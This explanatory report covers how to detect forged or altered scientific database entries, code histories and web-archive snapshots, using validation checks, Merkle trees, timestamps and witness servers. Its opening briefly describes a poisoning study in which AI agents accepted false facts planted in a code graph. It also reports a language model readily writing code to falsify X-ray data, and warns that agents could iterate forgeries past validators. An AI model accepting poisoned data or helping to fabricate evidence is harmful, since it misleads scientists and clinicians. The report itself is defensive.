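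*Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (2026) cites this result to explain why its system limits evidence by date, records where each item came from and audits the collection. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on stored data by writing false facts directly into a graph of computer code. Giving users read-only access blocked this attack. When AI agents compared the graph with other sources, the rate at which they blindly accepted false facts fell from 100 per cent to between 0 and 25 per cent. Maintainers of medical graphs could use both defences and also require at least two independent papers before a new link affects a ranking.

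### Warnings about AI-made deposits

Fabricating the evidence behind a deposit has become much easier. Reeves-McLaren (2026), in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, reports a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones. Experts were right 40 to 51 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Reeves-McLaren also found that a language model would take only minutes to write code to manipulate X-ray data, and would raise no ethical objection.

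*Nine changes needed to deliver a radical transformation in biodiversity measurement* warns that someone could fake photographs or sound recordings in a database of wildlife sightings to make a threatened species seem common where they want to build. In *Scientific slop*, Greenbaum (2026) argues that a false link between a gene variant and a disease becomes dangerous as soon as it enters a database and people treat it as fact.

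The three works warn about what could happen. None documents a campaign of AI-made deposits in a major database, and Greenbaum's is a conceptual argument without measurements. But the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because the survey of microscope images indicates that experts who looked at such a deposit might not recognise it as AI-made.

### Checking a deposit, from the cheapest test to the most expensive

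The cheapest checks ask whether the data are physically and statistically possible. Suppose a model places two carbon atoms at the coordinates (10.0, 4.0, 7.0) and (10.3, 4.4, 7.0), measured in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. The distance between them is

√(0.3² + 0.4² + 0²) = 0.5 ångströms.

Carbon atoms joined by an ordinary single bond are about 1.5 ångströms apart. A model that places two carbon atoms much closer together than this must be wrong, unless the depositor meant to record two alternative positions for one atom. A program can run this test on every nearby pair of atoms in seconds, and it would have flagged most of Murthy's models.

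Software can also compare the numbers in an entry with one another. Wlodawer and colleagues found a PDB entry, 2bsq, that listed 16,708 different reflections measured but 33,243 used to build the model. Nobody can use more reflections than they measured. The second number is 1.99 times the first, perhaps because reflections come in closely related pairs and one program counted each pair once while another counted both members. A later deposit of the same structure seems to have corrected the figure. A failed check is a reason to question the depositor, but the explanation may be innocent.

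For small molecules, journals and the CSD use the program checkCIF, which grades its alerts by seriousness. Rejecting structures automatically would be a mistake. When Reeves-McLaren ran a different automated test on 840 structures of the rock-salt type, among the simplest crystals known, only 50.8 per cent passed, and some of the failures were due to weaknesses in the test itself. An attacker can also run public software before depositing a structure and adjust the model until the alerts disappear, and an AI agent could do this many times. The CSD keeps some of its methods secret for this reason.

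The next step is to require the measurements as well as the finished model. Spek (2026), in *On the SHELX, PLATON and IUCr/checkCIF crystal structure validation platform*, recalls that archived reflection data were key to exposing the fraud of 2007. The *Acta Crystallographica* journals now require these data. Archiving them takes storage space and a little of honest depositors' time, but a forger then has to invent thousands of numbers that agree with the model. Murthy invented measurements for six entries but left out the signal from the liquid, which revealed the fraud. A forger with better software might include that signal.

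Raw files from the instrument are harder to fake. At large X-ray facilities, they record the beam's energy, the detector's settings and the time of each measurement, all of which must match how the machine was running that day. Wlodawer and colleagues noticed a PDB entry that listed an X-ray wavelength its stated type of generator could not have produced. They attributed this to carelessness, but the same comparison could expose a forgery.

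Reeves-McLaren argues that a forger would rarely know enough about an instrument to produce a convincing raw file. That may become less true as more raw files become public, because an agent could learn from them which settings go together. Asking the facility whether the experiment appears in its own logs would be safer, but this takes staff time on both sides, and a small laboratory may keep no log that an outsider can trust.

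Replication is the most expensive check and provides the strongest evidence, but few scientists do it without being asked. Reeves-McLaren cites a finding that 89 per cent of one family of porous materials had still not been remade by an independent group 5 to 11 years after publication. The journal *Organic Syntheses*, which has another laboratory repeat every procedure before publication, rejected 7.5 per cent of submissions between 2010 and 2016 because the procedures did not work.

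A database's maintainer could pay independent laboratories to repeat the experiments behind a random sample of entries. If 60 entries all pass, the maintainer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all entries would fail. If 5 per cent were bad, 60 passes in a row would occur only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, of the time. But if an attacker had planted ten false entries among 100,000, the same sample would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of including one. Random replication is therefore useful for measuring general reliability, but to look for tampering, a maintainer should spend most of the money on entries that would do serious harm if they were false, such as those drug developers use heavily.

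### When the custodian changes the data

All of these checks apply to a deposit as it arrives, so they don't protect against later changes by the organisation that keeps the data. In a letter to *The Lancet* published on 3 July 2025, the legal scholar Janet Freilich and the physician Aaron Kesselheim reported many such changes to US federal health datasets. i-Base's *US government has altered scientific datasets since 20 January* gives the letter's title as "Data manipulation within the US Federal Government".

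The sample contained 232 datasets, according to ScienceBlog's *Version Drift*. They came from the federal health department, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (its public health agency) and the department that serves military veterans. Freilich and Kesselheim compared each dataset with an earlier copy at the Internet Archive, looking for changes between 20 January and 25 March 2025. The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (2025) reports that 89 had changes to categories, such as column headings, and about 25 had changes to descriptive text. In total, about 114 datasets were altered, or 49 per cent of the sample. Only 15 of these carried a note about the change.

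According to Euronews (2025), someone replaced the word "gender" with "sex" in 106 datasets. One dataset, on veterans' use of health care in 2021, had stayed the same from its publication in 2022 until March 2025, when its "gender" column became "sex". If the veterans had stated their gender, the new heading misdescribes their answers, even though the numbers below it are unchanged. A researcher who downloaded the file in April would have had no way to tell that the heading had been changed.

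The researchers suspected that the agencies were following a presidential order of 20 January about the use of the two words. The agencies had neither confirmed nor explained the changes when Euronews reported on them, so it is unclear whether anyone meant to mislead the data's users. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the new wording made the description more consistent. But whatever the motive, an unrecorded change to a column's meaning can lead a careful scientist to a wrong answer.

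The 49 per cent share does not apply to federal data in general, because the researchers could study only datasets with an archived copy. They also compared words, not numbers, so the study provides no evidence on whether numbers were altered.

A public change log addresses this problem. For each change, it should give the old and new values, the date, the reason and the person or office responsible. The Cambridge centre's account of its paper-mill case is a good example. Its dated updates go back to April 2022 and list the structures that the centre cleared as well as those it retracted. Each entry takes little work, but somebody has to maintain the log for as long as the database exists.

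A custodian who wants to hide a change can leave it out of the change log. The federal datasets had a place for recording changes, but in most of the altered ones it was still empty in early May. Outsiders therefore need a way to check the log against the data. Permanent identifiers built from hashes would show them that a file has changed, and rescue copies of government data held by other organisations would let them see which words or numbers differ.

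## Keeping a record of changes that cannot be rewritten unnoticed

On 4 November 2003, someone added two lines to a public copy of the Linux source code without submitting them for review. Linux's developers kept their main record in a program called BitKeeper. For people who disliked BitKeeper, its maker, Larry McVoy, ran a copy in an older system, CVS. According to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), an intruder had apparently broken into the server that held this copy.

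The lines looked like routine error checking, but they contained "= 0" where a programmer would normally write "== 0". In the programming language C, "== 0" tests whether a value is zero, while "= 0" sets it to zero. The value was the ID number of the user running the program, and zero is the administrator's ID. Any program that called one function in a particular invalid way would have gained complete control of the computer.

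The false entries carried the username of David Miller, a trusted developer, who denied making them. McVoy (2003) pointed out in *BK2CVS problem* that the entries lacked the reference to the main record that genuine entries had. A nightly program that compared hashes of the public copy and McVoy's own copy had already emailed a warning that they differed. McVoy noticed the problem the next morning and had repaired the public copy by the afternoon. The comparisons had begun because users complained about out-of-date files, according to McVoy's August 2003 message, *BK2CVS problem (fixed)*.

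Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said the change could not have reached a release. The people who merged code through BitKeeper did not use the copy, and someone would have read any emailed patch to such a central file. McVoy thought that a developer working from the copy could have unknowingly sent in a patch that included the two lines. His worry seems justified, because a reader could easily have overlooked one missing equals sign. Nobody has identified the intruder.

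McVoy caught the change by keeping a second complete copy that the intruder had not touched. Most readers of a reference work cannot keep a complete copy, and its administrators may control every copy on its servers. But an outsider can make nearly the same comparison by keeping a few hashes.

### From a chain of hashes to a tree

Suppose an encyclopedia article has 1,000 revisions. The software hashes revision 1. It then hashes revision 2 together with the hash of revision 1, revision 3 together with that result, and so on. If H is the hash function, the hash for revision *n* is

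*h*ₙ = H(revision *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁).

If an administrator changes a drug dose in revision 3, the hashes for revisions 3 to 1,000 all change. The administrator can recompute these 998 hashes in well under a second, and the chain will look sound again. However, the last hash will no longer match the copy an outsider saved last week. That copy, 32 bytes long with SHA-256, is enough to expose a change to any of the 1,000 revisions.

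A hash chain is inconvenient for checking one old revision. To get from revision 3 to the last hash, a reader needs a hash for every revision in between, which could mean 32 gigabytes of hashes for a work with a billion revisions.

A Merkle tree reduces this to less than a kilobyte. The software hashes each revision separately, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It then pairs up the results and repeats the process until one hash, the root, remains. With eight revisions, a reader who knows the root and wants to check revision 3 needs only three more hashes:

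1. The hash of revision 4, which the reader combines with the hash of revision 3.
2. The hash covering revisions 1 and 2, which the reader combines with the result.
3. The hash covering revisions 5 to 8, which should then give the root.

If the final result matches the root, revision 3 was in the tree exactly as the reader sees it. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of revisions the tree can hold. Thirty doublings give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, so a proof for a tree of a billion revisions takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

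| Revisions | Hashes to check one revision in a chain, at most | Hashes to check one revision in a Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 bytes | 96 bytes |
| 1 million | 32 megabytes | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 32 gigabytes | 960 bytes |

English Wikipedia has had more than a billion edits. A hash tree for a billion revisions contains about two billion hashes and takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

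A reader can also use the tree to check that new revisions have been added without changing the old ones. Suppose the reader kept the root when there were four revisions, and there are now eight. The operator supplies the hash covering revisions 5 to 8. The reader combines it with the old root and should get the new one. If somebody has since altered revision 3, the operator won't be able to find a hash that combines with the old root to give the new one. The check takes the same effort whether an intruder changed one old revision or an AI agent with a stolen password changed a million.

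### Publishing the root and proving its date

An outsider needs a copy of the root that the administrators cannot change later. Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta worked out how to do this in 1991 while looking for a way to prove a digital document's age. If a service simply added the time to a document's hash and signed it, everyone would have to trust the service not to backdate anything. Haber and Stornetta proposed chaining the hashes of all the documents that customers submitted, so that nobody could later insert one between two others. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used the idea since 1995. Surety printed its current hash in the New York Times, so rewriting the chain unnoticed would also have required replacing old copies of the newspaper in libraries.

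Starling Lab, a Stanford research group that works on digital evidence, distinguishes proving that a file already existed on a certain date from the easier task of proving that it is recent. A photograph that includes today's newspaper, for example, cannot have been taken before today. To prove that the file is as old as claimed, its owner needs a record from that date which nobody could have added afterwards.

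RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, uses the simpler method of a signing service. A company called a timestamping authority receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. This is quick and precise, but the reader has to trust the authority to be honest, keep its clock accurate and protect its secret key. Anyone who steals the key can create timestamps for any past date, which casts doubt on the genuine ones too.

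OpenTimestamps, a free service that Peter Todd launched in 2016, replaces the authority with Bitcoin's public record of transactions. Todd explains in *OpenTimestamps announcement* that the service's servers collect hashes from many users, build a Merkle tree and put the root into one Bitcoin transaction. Ten thousand files need only one transaction. Thousands of computers keep copies of Bitcoin's record, and rewriting an old part of it would take an enormous amount of computing. The reader has to trust that this remains true and that SHA-256 stays unbroken, but does not have to trust the OpenTimestamps servers, which can go offline but cannot forge a date.

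A Bitcoin timestamp is less precise than one from a timestamping authority. Todd estimates that a Bitcoin block's stated time is probably within two or three hours of the true time, and almost certainly within a day. The maintainer gets a provisional timestamp in about a second and can download the full proof a few hours later. Until the maintainer downloads it, the timestamp depends on a server that might disappear, so maintainers should always save the full proof.

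Timestamps are particularly useful after a break-in. If a database's staff know that an intruder got in on 3 May, they don't need to suspect any record timestamped in April and can concentrate on the rest. Todd warns that this fails if nobody knows when the intruder arrived. Timestamps also don't help with later records, because the intruder could have timestamped altered data. And a timestamp doesn't show that a document was the only version. Someone could timestamp one page giving a dose of 40 milligrams and another giving 400, then later present whichever suits them.

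Maintainers must preserve the data as well as its hash. The forum post *timestamping through the Singularity* considers a future in which an AI rewrites the historical record. Its author timestamped hashes of the download files for pirate libraries holding about 90 million scientific articles and 7 million books. The proof works only if somebody preserves the hashes, the timestamps, the download files and at least some of the articles and books. One commenter objected that an AI able to alter all physical evidence could alter the Bitcoin record too. An intruder on one organisation's servers can't do that, so a maintainer who keeps copies and proofs with two or three unrelated institutions is well protected against that kind of attack.

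How often to publish a root depends on how many changes arrive, because administrators can still rewrite anything added since the last one unnoticed. At 4.5 million edits a month, English Wikipedia would accumulate more than a million unprotected edits between weekly roots, but only about 6,000 between hourly ones.

### Witnesses who compare roots

Operators could still cheat by keeping two trees, showing one to most readers and the other, with a false dose in it, to a hospital. Each tree would pass every test described so far, and the hospital would discover the fraud only by comparing its root with someone else's.

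Servers run by outside organisations, called witnesses, make that comparison routinely. A witness stores the last root it saw from each log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness requires proof that the new tree contains the old one unchanged, and signs the new root only if the proof is correct. The technical specification *tlog cosignature* calls for readers' software to check for enough of these signatures before relying on a root.

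Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* recommends requiring signatures from a set number out of a fixed group of witnesses. That number determines how many witnesses the operator must corrupt or hack to maintain two histories. If readers require seven signatures from a group of ten, the operator needs 14 signatures for two histories, so at least four witnesses must sign both. An honest witness would refuse, so the operator would have to corrupt or hack four organisations. If readers required only five signatures, the operator could show one history to five witnesses and the other to the remaining five, even if every witness were honest.

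This calculation assumes that everyone uses the same group of witnesses. A participant on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project developing a small transparency log, considered what happens when a reader and the person checking the log trust entirely different witnesses. The operator could then show each group of witnesses a different history without anyone noticing. A reference work should therefore name its witnesses publicly and choose ones that don't share an employer, a government or a hosting company.

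### Certificate Transparency as a working example

A large system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, already protects web browsing. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Before Certificate Transparency, a hacker who broke into an authority could obtain a false certificate for the bank, and the bank might never find out.

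With Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs built on Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari generally reject certificates without these promises. A bank, for example, can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it did not request. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a specification from the internet standards body IETF, explains that anyone who has seen a promise can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log's operator cannot provide that proof, the signed promise is evidence against it.

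Browsers accept the promise first and leave the proof for later, because waiting would slow down every visit. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, writes that newer transparency logs have the reader's software check the proof and give stronger protection against split histories. A reference work starting now should copy the newer design, since sending 960 bytes with an article would not noticeably slow its loading.

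The bank also has a strong reason to watch. Many encyclopedia articles have nobody with a similar interest, though editors who already follow a page could receive an alert when its logged history changes. Scientific databases have less of this problem, because a laboratory can watch for changes to its own deposits. It needs an efficient search to find them among millions of others, which Certificate Transparency lacks. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft for logs of the keys used in private messaging, includes such a search.

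With such a log, the agencies that changed US health datasets without noting the changes would have had to either add a dated public entry or leave files that no longer matched their logged hashes.

### What Git, Wikipedia and scientific identifiers provide now

Git comes closest to the full design. Each commit contains the previous commit's hash and a hash covering all the project's files, so the latest hash depends on the entire history. Gwern, an independent writer, points out that timestamping this one hash proves that everything before it existed by that time. But Git has no witnesses, so a hosting site could send one user a history without the latest security fix and another the complete one, and both would pass Git's own checks.

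Git also relies on SHA-1, an old hash function. For roughly $10,000, according to developers' meeting notes on the Git mailing list, researchers can create a collision, meaning two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker could prepare a harmless file and a malicious one that collide, persuade a maintainer to accept the harmless one, and later swap them on a server without changing any hash. The attacker has to create both files, since nobody has shown a practical way to match the hash of a file that an honest developer wrote. Git's standard version also checks for signs of the known collision method, but according to the same notes, some other programs that handle Git repositories may not.

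In late 2018, the Git project chose SHA-256 to replace SHA-1, according to its transition plan. In June 2025, *Add SHA-256 by default as a breaking change* (carlson, 2025) proposed changes that let users test SHA-256 as the default, because the developers had not tested it adequately that way. Git 3.0 is due to make the switch, and in *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more*, Corbet (2025) expected that release sometime in 2026. But as of September 2026, Git still used SHA-1 by default and GitHub did not support SHA-256 repositories, according to DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the Horizon*. Until GitHub supports them, a maintainer can compute a SHA-256 hash of the complete source at each release and timestamp the hash.

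Wikipedia's version history has much less protection. Its software used to store a SHA-1 hash for each revision, but did not link one revision's hash to the next. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Rethink rev_sha1 field*, a developer asked what the hashes were for, since they took up about a fifth of one of the largest tables in the database, and noted that the hashes could not prove authenticity without a Merkle tree and a stronger hash function. The staff decided to drop the hashes to save space, and were removing the column from the live databases in December 2025.

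The software still stores a SHA-1 hash of each piece of content and calculates a revision's hash from it when needed. During the change, an engineer found that some of these hashes were missing on the German and Italian editions of Wikivoyage, a travel guide. A colleague wrote a script to fill them in, then confirmed that all 1,612,372 current revisions on the German edition matched the old values. The repair was sensible, but an intruder using the storage route could rewrite the hashes just as easily.

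The best protection for Wikipedia's history comes from its dumps, complete copies of the public text that the Wikimedia Foundation lets anyone download. The older dumps came with MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, and both algorithms are broken. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes the new dumps, which come with a list of SHA-256 hashes, but it doesn't mention a digital signature. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now directs people to the new files. The hash list is stored beside the files it covers, so a careful user needs a copy of the list from somewhere else. One volunteer has been building a service that timestamps the dumps with OpenTimestamps, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *SHA-256 digest for wiki dumps*.

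By comparing two dumps from different months, an outsider can do for Wikipedia what McVoy did for Linux. Every revision in the older dump should also be in the newer one, with the same text. Administrators delete or hide some revisions for good reasons, so a missing one proves little by itself, but changed text under the same revision number would be hard to explain innocently. The older copy should come from a mirror site or another outside organisation. Wikimedia's staff encourage people to keep such copies, and one wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that "the more backups and mirrors, the better".

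Hashes can also make citations more reliable. A GenBank accession number is not calculated from the sequence it refers to, so a reader has to trust the database to return the right one. Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, calculates identifiers for files, folders, commits and releases from the code itself. A reader can recalculate an identifier to confirm that the code is what the author cited, without relying on a registry. The SWHID website reports that these identifiers, called SWHIDs, became an international standard on 23 April 2025. However, ISO's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID) Specification V1.2* (2025) relies on SHA-1, so SWHIDs share Git's weakness against pairs of files made to have the same hash.

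Scientists can do something similar for a single statement, such as a link between a gene variant and a disease. A format called the nanopublication packages the statement with its evidence and its author's name, and the package's web address usually contains a hash of the contents. If someone changes the disease named in the statement, the package no longer matches its address. A correction also needs a new address, so readers who follow an old citation will find the uncorrected statement unless their software looks for newer versions.

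| Record | Hash function | Does each version depend on earlier ones? | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git repository | SHA-1 by default | Yes | Whether the history still includes everything they downloaded before |
| Wikipedia's database | SHA-1 | No | Very little without an older copy |
| Wikipedia's new dumps | SHA-256 | No | Whether a file matches a hash or timestamp from elsewhere |
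| Software Heritage identifier | SHA-1 | Yes, for commits and releases | Whether the code is what the author cited |
| Nanopublication | SHA-256 | No | Whether the statement matches its address |

### False entries and stolen keys

If an ordinary edit introduces a false dose, a Merkle tree preserves it just as it would a correct one, as any version history does. Witnesses will not catch the error because they do not check the content of entries. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often check that the operator has behaved correctly but forget to check whether the entries are safe to rely on.

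Such a history still helps against false edits. An intruder with an administrator's password can no longer insert a falsehood into an old revision unnoticed, and has to add a new revision, which patrollers might see. When patrollers catch it, they can be sure the list of the account's other edits is complete, so they know what else to examine.

A thief with the operator's key can sign false new entries but cannot rewrite old ones, because the witnesses would refuse to sign a root that did not extend the last. When someone steals a key for signing software, timestamps help identify the signatures made before the theft. If a developer's laptop disappeared on 1 March, signatures timestamped in February are still trustworthy, while the rest need checking. A thief who copies the key without taking the laptop is more dangerous, because the developer may not know when the theft happened and therefore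 which signatures to check.

### Deletions and late starts

Privacy law can require deletions from a history that nobody is supposed to change. European law, for example, gives people a right to have some personal information erased, and Wikipedia's oversighters already hide home addresses and phone numbers. The usual solution is to keep only hashes in the tree and store the text separately. An administrator can then delete the text and leave the hash, and every other revision's proof still works.

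A bare hash can reveal short pieces of text, though. There are only a billion nine-digit phone numbers, and a home computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. MediaWiki, the program that runs Wikipedia, hides the hash of a deleted revision along with its text, according to a help page on the Debian Wiki, which uses the same program. An operator cannot later hide the hashes in a public tree. The software should therefore add a long random number to each revision before hashing it, store the number with the text, and delete both together so that nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash. Lawyers may still disagree about whether that hash counts as personal information, so an operator should get legal advice before building the system.

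An attacker might also write illegal or private material directly into a log, hoping to force its operator to shut it down. Sigsum limits this risk by storing as little information as possible with each entry. Usernames and edit summaries need the same care as article text, because people put phone numbers in them too.

A corrupt administrator could delete material to destroy evidence. The operator should therefore log every deletion as a new entry, like any other change, but leave out the deleted material. Outsiders will know that something was deleted, even though they cannot read it, and can ask a second trusted group to review the deletion.

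A root cannot reveal tampering that happened before it was published. If Wikipedia published its first root tomorrow, the root would protect old revisions as they stand tomorrow, including anything an intruder had altered in 2019. Before publishing the first root, a maintainer can partly make up for this by comparing the live database with old dumps from mirror sites, or a code project's history with copies on former contributors' computers. Timestamping those old copies costs almost nothing and makes any later change to them detectable, though it does not prove that they are genuine.

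## Checking that an archived copy is authentic

An old copy of a page is useful evidence only if it is genuine. Suppose a drug regulator's live page gives a daily limit of 400 milligrams, and an editor has a snapshot from 2019 that says 40. The snapshot could be wrong because the site sent the archive a page that ordinary visitors never saw, because somebody changed the stored copy later, or because the browser is mixing newer material into the old page. An editor who wants to use the snapshot as evidence can check it in five steps:

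1. Find out which archive holds it and who runs that archive.
2. Look for captures of the same page that other organisations made themselves.
3. Compare the words and numbers in the captures, not a hash of the whole page.
4. Check any signature or timestamp, and work out exactly what it covers.
5. Write down what remains uncertain.

### Altered snapshots on archive.today

The service archive.today saves web pages at users' request. It is not connected to the Internet Archive, and its operator is anonymous. In February 2026, English Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to archive.today on around 400,000 pages, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*.

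The operator of archive.today was in a dispute with Jani Patokallio, a blogger who had written in 2023 about who might be behind the service. From January 2026, the page the site used to screen out bots contained code that made each visitor's browser contact Patokallio's blog about three times a second, apparently to overload it. On 7 February, English Wikipedia's editors began a formal discussion about whether to keep linking to archive.today.

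Mitchsavl, in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, dates the first evidence of altered snapshots to 18 February. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack* reports that the operator had apparently replaced an alias with Patokallio's name in a snapshot of somebody else's blog post, which made it look as if Patokallio had commented there. The alias seems to have been the name of a real person who had once asked the service to remove something. A commenter on Hacker News adds that some snapshots of social media pages had also changed to show Patokallio's name as that of the account logged in when archive.today saved the page.

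The operator soon restored the original names, so anyone who opened the snapshots later would have found nothing wrong. But somebody had already saved the altered pages in Megalodon, a Japanese archive. Its captures from 19 and 20 February show Patokallio's name, and one editor linked to archived copies of the altered pages in the discussion. A snapshot should never change after its capture date, so two views of the same snapshot that show different names are strong evidence of tampering, even for someone who doesn't know which name the original page contained.

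### The case for keeping the links

More than 200 editors took part in the discussion, which ended on 20 February with a decision to stop using archive.today and remove the links to it. The main objection was that many sources survived only there. Without those copies, readers cannot check the sentences that cite them. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that 15 per cent of the links were irreplaceable, which would be about 104,000.

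Some editors also argued that archive.today was harder to censor than certain other archives, according to a discussion summary quoted in Tildes' *archive today is directing a ddos attack against my blog*. The Internet Archive has offices and staff, and it lets website owners exclude their pages. The operator of archive.today refused most such requests and was hard to sue.

Another editor asked how one unusual incident could show that the operator was willing to alter snapshots in general. The editor also complained that the discussion had closed just over seven hours after the report of tampering, though Mitchsavl's dates put the gap at about two days.

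The objectors were right that a few altered pages are weak evidence about archive.today's hundreds of millions of others, most of which are probably accurate. But readers can't tell which pages the operator has altered, because the service keeps no public record of changes and often holds the only copy. A snapshot can still help a researcher find a better source, but it should not be the only evidence used to settle a dispute.

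The operator's later behaviour strengthened the case for removal. Patokallio's own account, *archive.yesterday* on Gyrovague, describes how in June archive.today began redirecting people who clicked its links on Wikipedia to the Tehran Times website. An anonymous user, whom Patokallio took to be the operator, then threatened to delete every page that Wikipedia linked to. On 15 June Wikimedia blocked new links to the service on all its projects.

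### How outsiders can change what a snapshot displays

An attacker may be able to change what readers see in an archive without breaking into it. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner demonstrated this on the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine in 2017, in *Rewriting History*. They chose a 2011 snapshot of reuters.com that included material from projecthaile.com, a web address that nobody owned any more, and bought that address. When a reader opened the snapshot, the browser fetched the missing material from the live web, so the researchers could supply whatever they liked without changing the stored copy. They replaced headlines and pictures with implausible ones, confirmed that the attack worked, and switched it off.

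In another attack, the attacker also obtains an abandoned web address but saves the false material in the Wayback Machine itself. If a page archived in 2011 is missing a part, the archive fills the gap with the copy of that part closest in date, which may be the one the attacker saved yesterday.

The researchers found that a large fraction of archived pages were vulnerable to at least one of their attacks, though usually only the owner of a particular address could carry one out. *Measuring and Improving Security and Privacy on the Web* (Lerner, 2017) reports very similar trends for the 500 most popular sites and for a dataset drawn from the top million.

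The Internet Archive responded the same year by sending browsers a Content Security Policy, an instruction not to load material from outside the archive. This blocked the attack on the Reuters page. The archive also began listing, under "About this capture", when it had saved each part of a page. The list does not stop the second attack, but a reader who sees that a script in a 2011 page was saved in 2026 has good reason to be suspicious.

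Eight years later, in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) looked at what a website's owner could do to archived snapshots of that site. They submitted at least 195 of their own pages to each of eight archives and recorded which internet addresses the archives used to fetch them.

| Archive | Operator | Internet addresses seen | Could a site's owner change its snapshots after capture? |
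|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Internet Archive | 19 | Yes |
| archive.today | Unknown | 47 | No |
| Perma.cc | Harvard Library Innovation Lab | 4 | Yes |
| Megalodon | Affility, a company | 3 | Only in one viewing mode |
| Ghost Archive | Unknown | 1 | Yes |
| Arquivo.pt | Portugal's national science foundation | 2 | Yes |
| FreezePage | USONSE, a company | 1 | Yes |
| Conifer | Rhizome, an arts organisation | 1 | Yes |

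An archive that always fetches pages from the same few IP addresses is easy to recognise, so a dishonest site can send it one page and everyone else another. All 19 of the Wayback Machine's addresses, for example, belonged to the Internet Archive's own network. An archive deceived this way stores exactly what it received, so no later check of its files will reveal the substitution.

Changing a snapshot after capture requires the site's owner to plant code in the page beforehand. The Wayback Machine added a Content Security Policy in 2017 to prevent such changes, but the policy did not cover the archive's own error pages. Planted code got around it by opening an error page inside the snapshot and loading new material from there. A politician could use this method to remove a promise from an archived copy of their own site.

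archive.today was the only one of the eight that resisted changes after capture, because it strips working code out of the pages it saves. The archive whose snapshots were best protected from outsiders was therefore the one whose operator altered them.

Megalodon's weakness gives little reason to doubt its captures of the altered pages. The owner of the captured site was best placed to exploit the weakness, and that was archive.today's operator, who had no reason to fabricate evidence against their own service.

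Perma.cc released several fixes after hearing from the researchers. Megalodon had made fixes during the study, but these did not cover a viewing mode that hides the toolbar. The Internet Archive acknowledged the findings and was discussing solutions when the paper appeared. Until an archive has fixed such problems, an editor should rely on the file the archive collected, not on the page as displayed in a browser. The DSHR's blog post *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (2017) gives the same advice for legal evidence.

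Archives also face ordinary break-ins. In October 2024 intruders stole a database of 31 million login records from the Internet Archive and defaced its home page. An intruder with deeper access could change stored pages directly.

### Finding captures that are independent

An archive's operator can change any snapshot on its own servers. The research group WS-DL demonstrated this with a private archive in *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017). The archive saved a NASA page about carbon dioxide levels in July 2017, and by October the same snapshot displayed different content. If no other organisation had saved the page, nobody could have proved its original content.

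Copies in other archives helped settle a dispute in 2018. Joy-Ann Reid, a US television host, said hackers had added offensive posts to the Wayback Machine's copies of her old blog. The Internet Archive found no sign of this. According to DSHR's blog, the Library of Congress and archive.today also held the disputed posts, so a hacker would have had to break into three separate archives. The case also showed how easily evidence can disappear from a single archive. After someone added an exclusion request to the live blog, the Wayback Machine automatically hid all its copies.

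The benefit of several copies depends on how independent they are. Suppose five archives each have a 10 per cent chance of being compromised. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least three of the five are compromised is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or 0.86 per cent. If all five copied their snapshot from a single source, a compromise of that source puts the same false text in all of them. The probability is then 10 per cent, no better than with one archive.

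An editor should check how each archive got its copy. Some archives import snapshots from others, and an imported snapshot counts as the same capture as the original. Two captures from the same hour can both be wrong if the original site was hacked at the time, so captures from different months are more useful. Two archives may also have the same owner. heise online lists Ghost Archive among the safer replacements for archive.today, but nobody knows who runs either one. Patokallio noticed that a Hacker News account with a name linked to archive.today had promoted Ghost Archive. This is weak evidence of a connection, but it is a reason not to treat the two as independent.

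Common Crawl, a non-profit group that has collected samples of the web since 2008, is a good place to look for a second copy. Crawlback's *Common Crawl archive search* can find pages in the group's collection of more than 300 billion, which overlaps only partly with the Wayback Machine's. A page's absence from Common Crawl does not prove that a copy found elsewhere is fake, because the group does not try to save everything.

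Independent captures of news articles are becoming harder to find. In June 2026, Techdirt's *wayback machine* reported that more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Internet Archive's access. Major publishers had begun doing so because they feared AI companies would take their articles from the archive. Editors who cite these sites should save each page in more than one place while it is still available.

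### Why the same snapshot gives different hashes

Mohamed Aturban and colleagues tested whether a change in a snapshot's hash over time is a reliable sign of tampering in their 2023 study, *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*. They downloaded 16,627 snapshots from 17 public archives 39 times each over 442 days. Each hash covered the page and everything embedded in it, such as images and style sheets.

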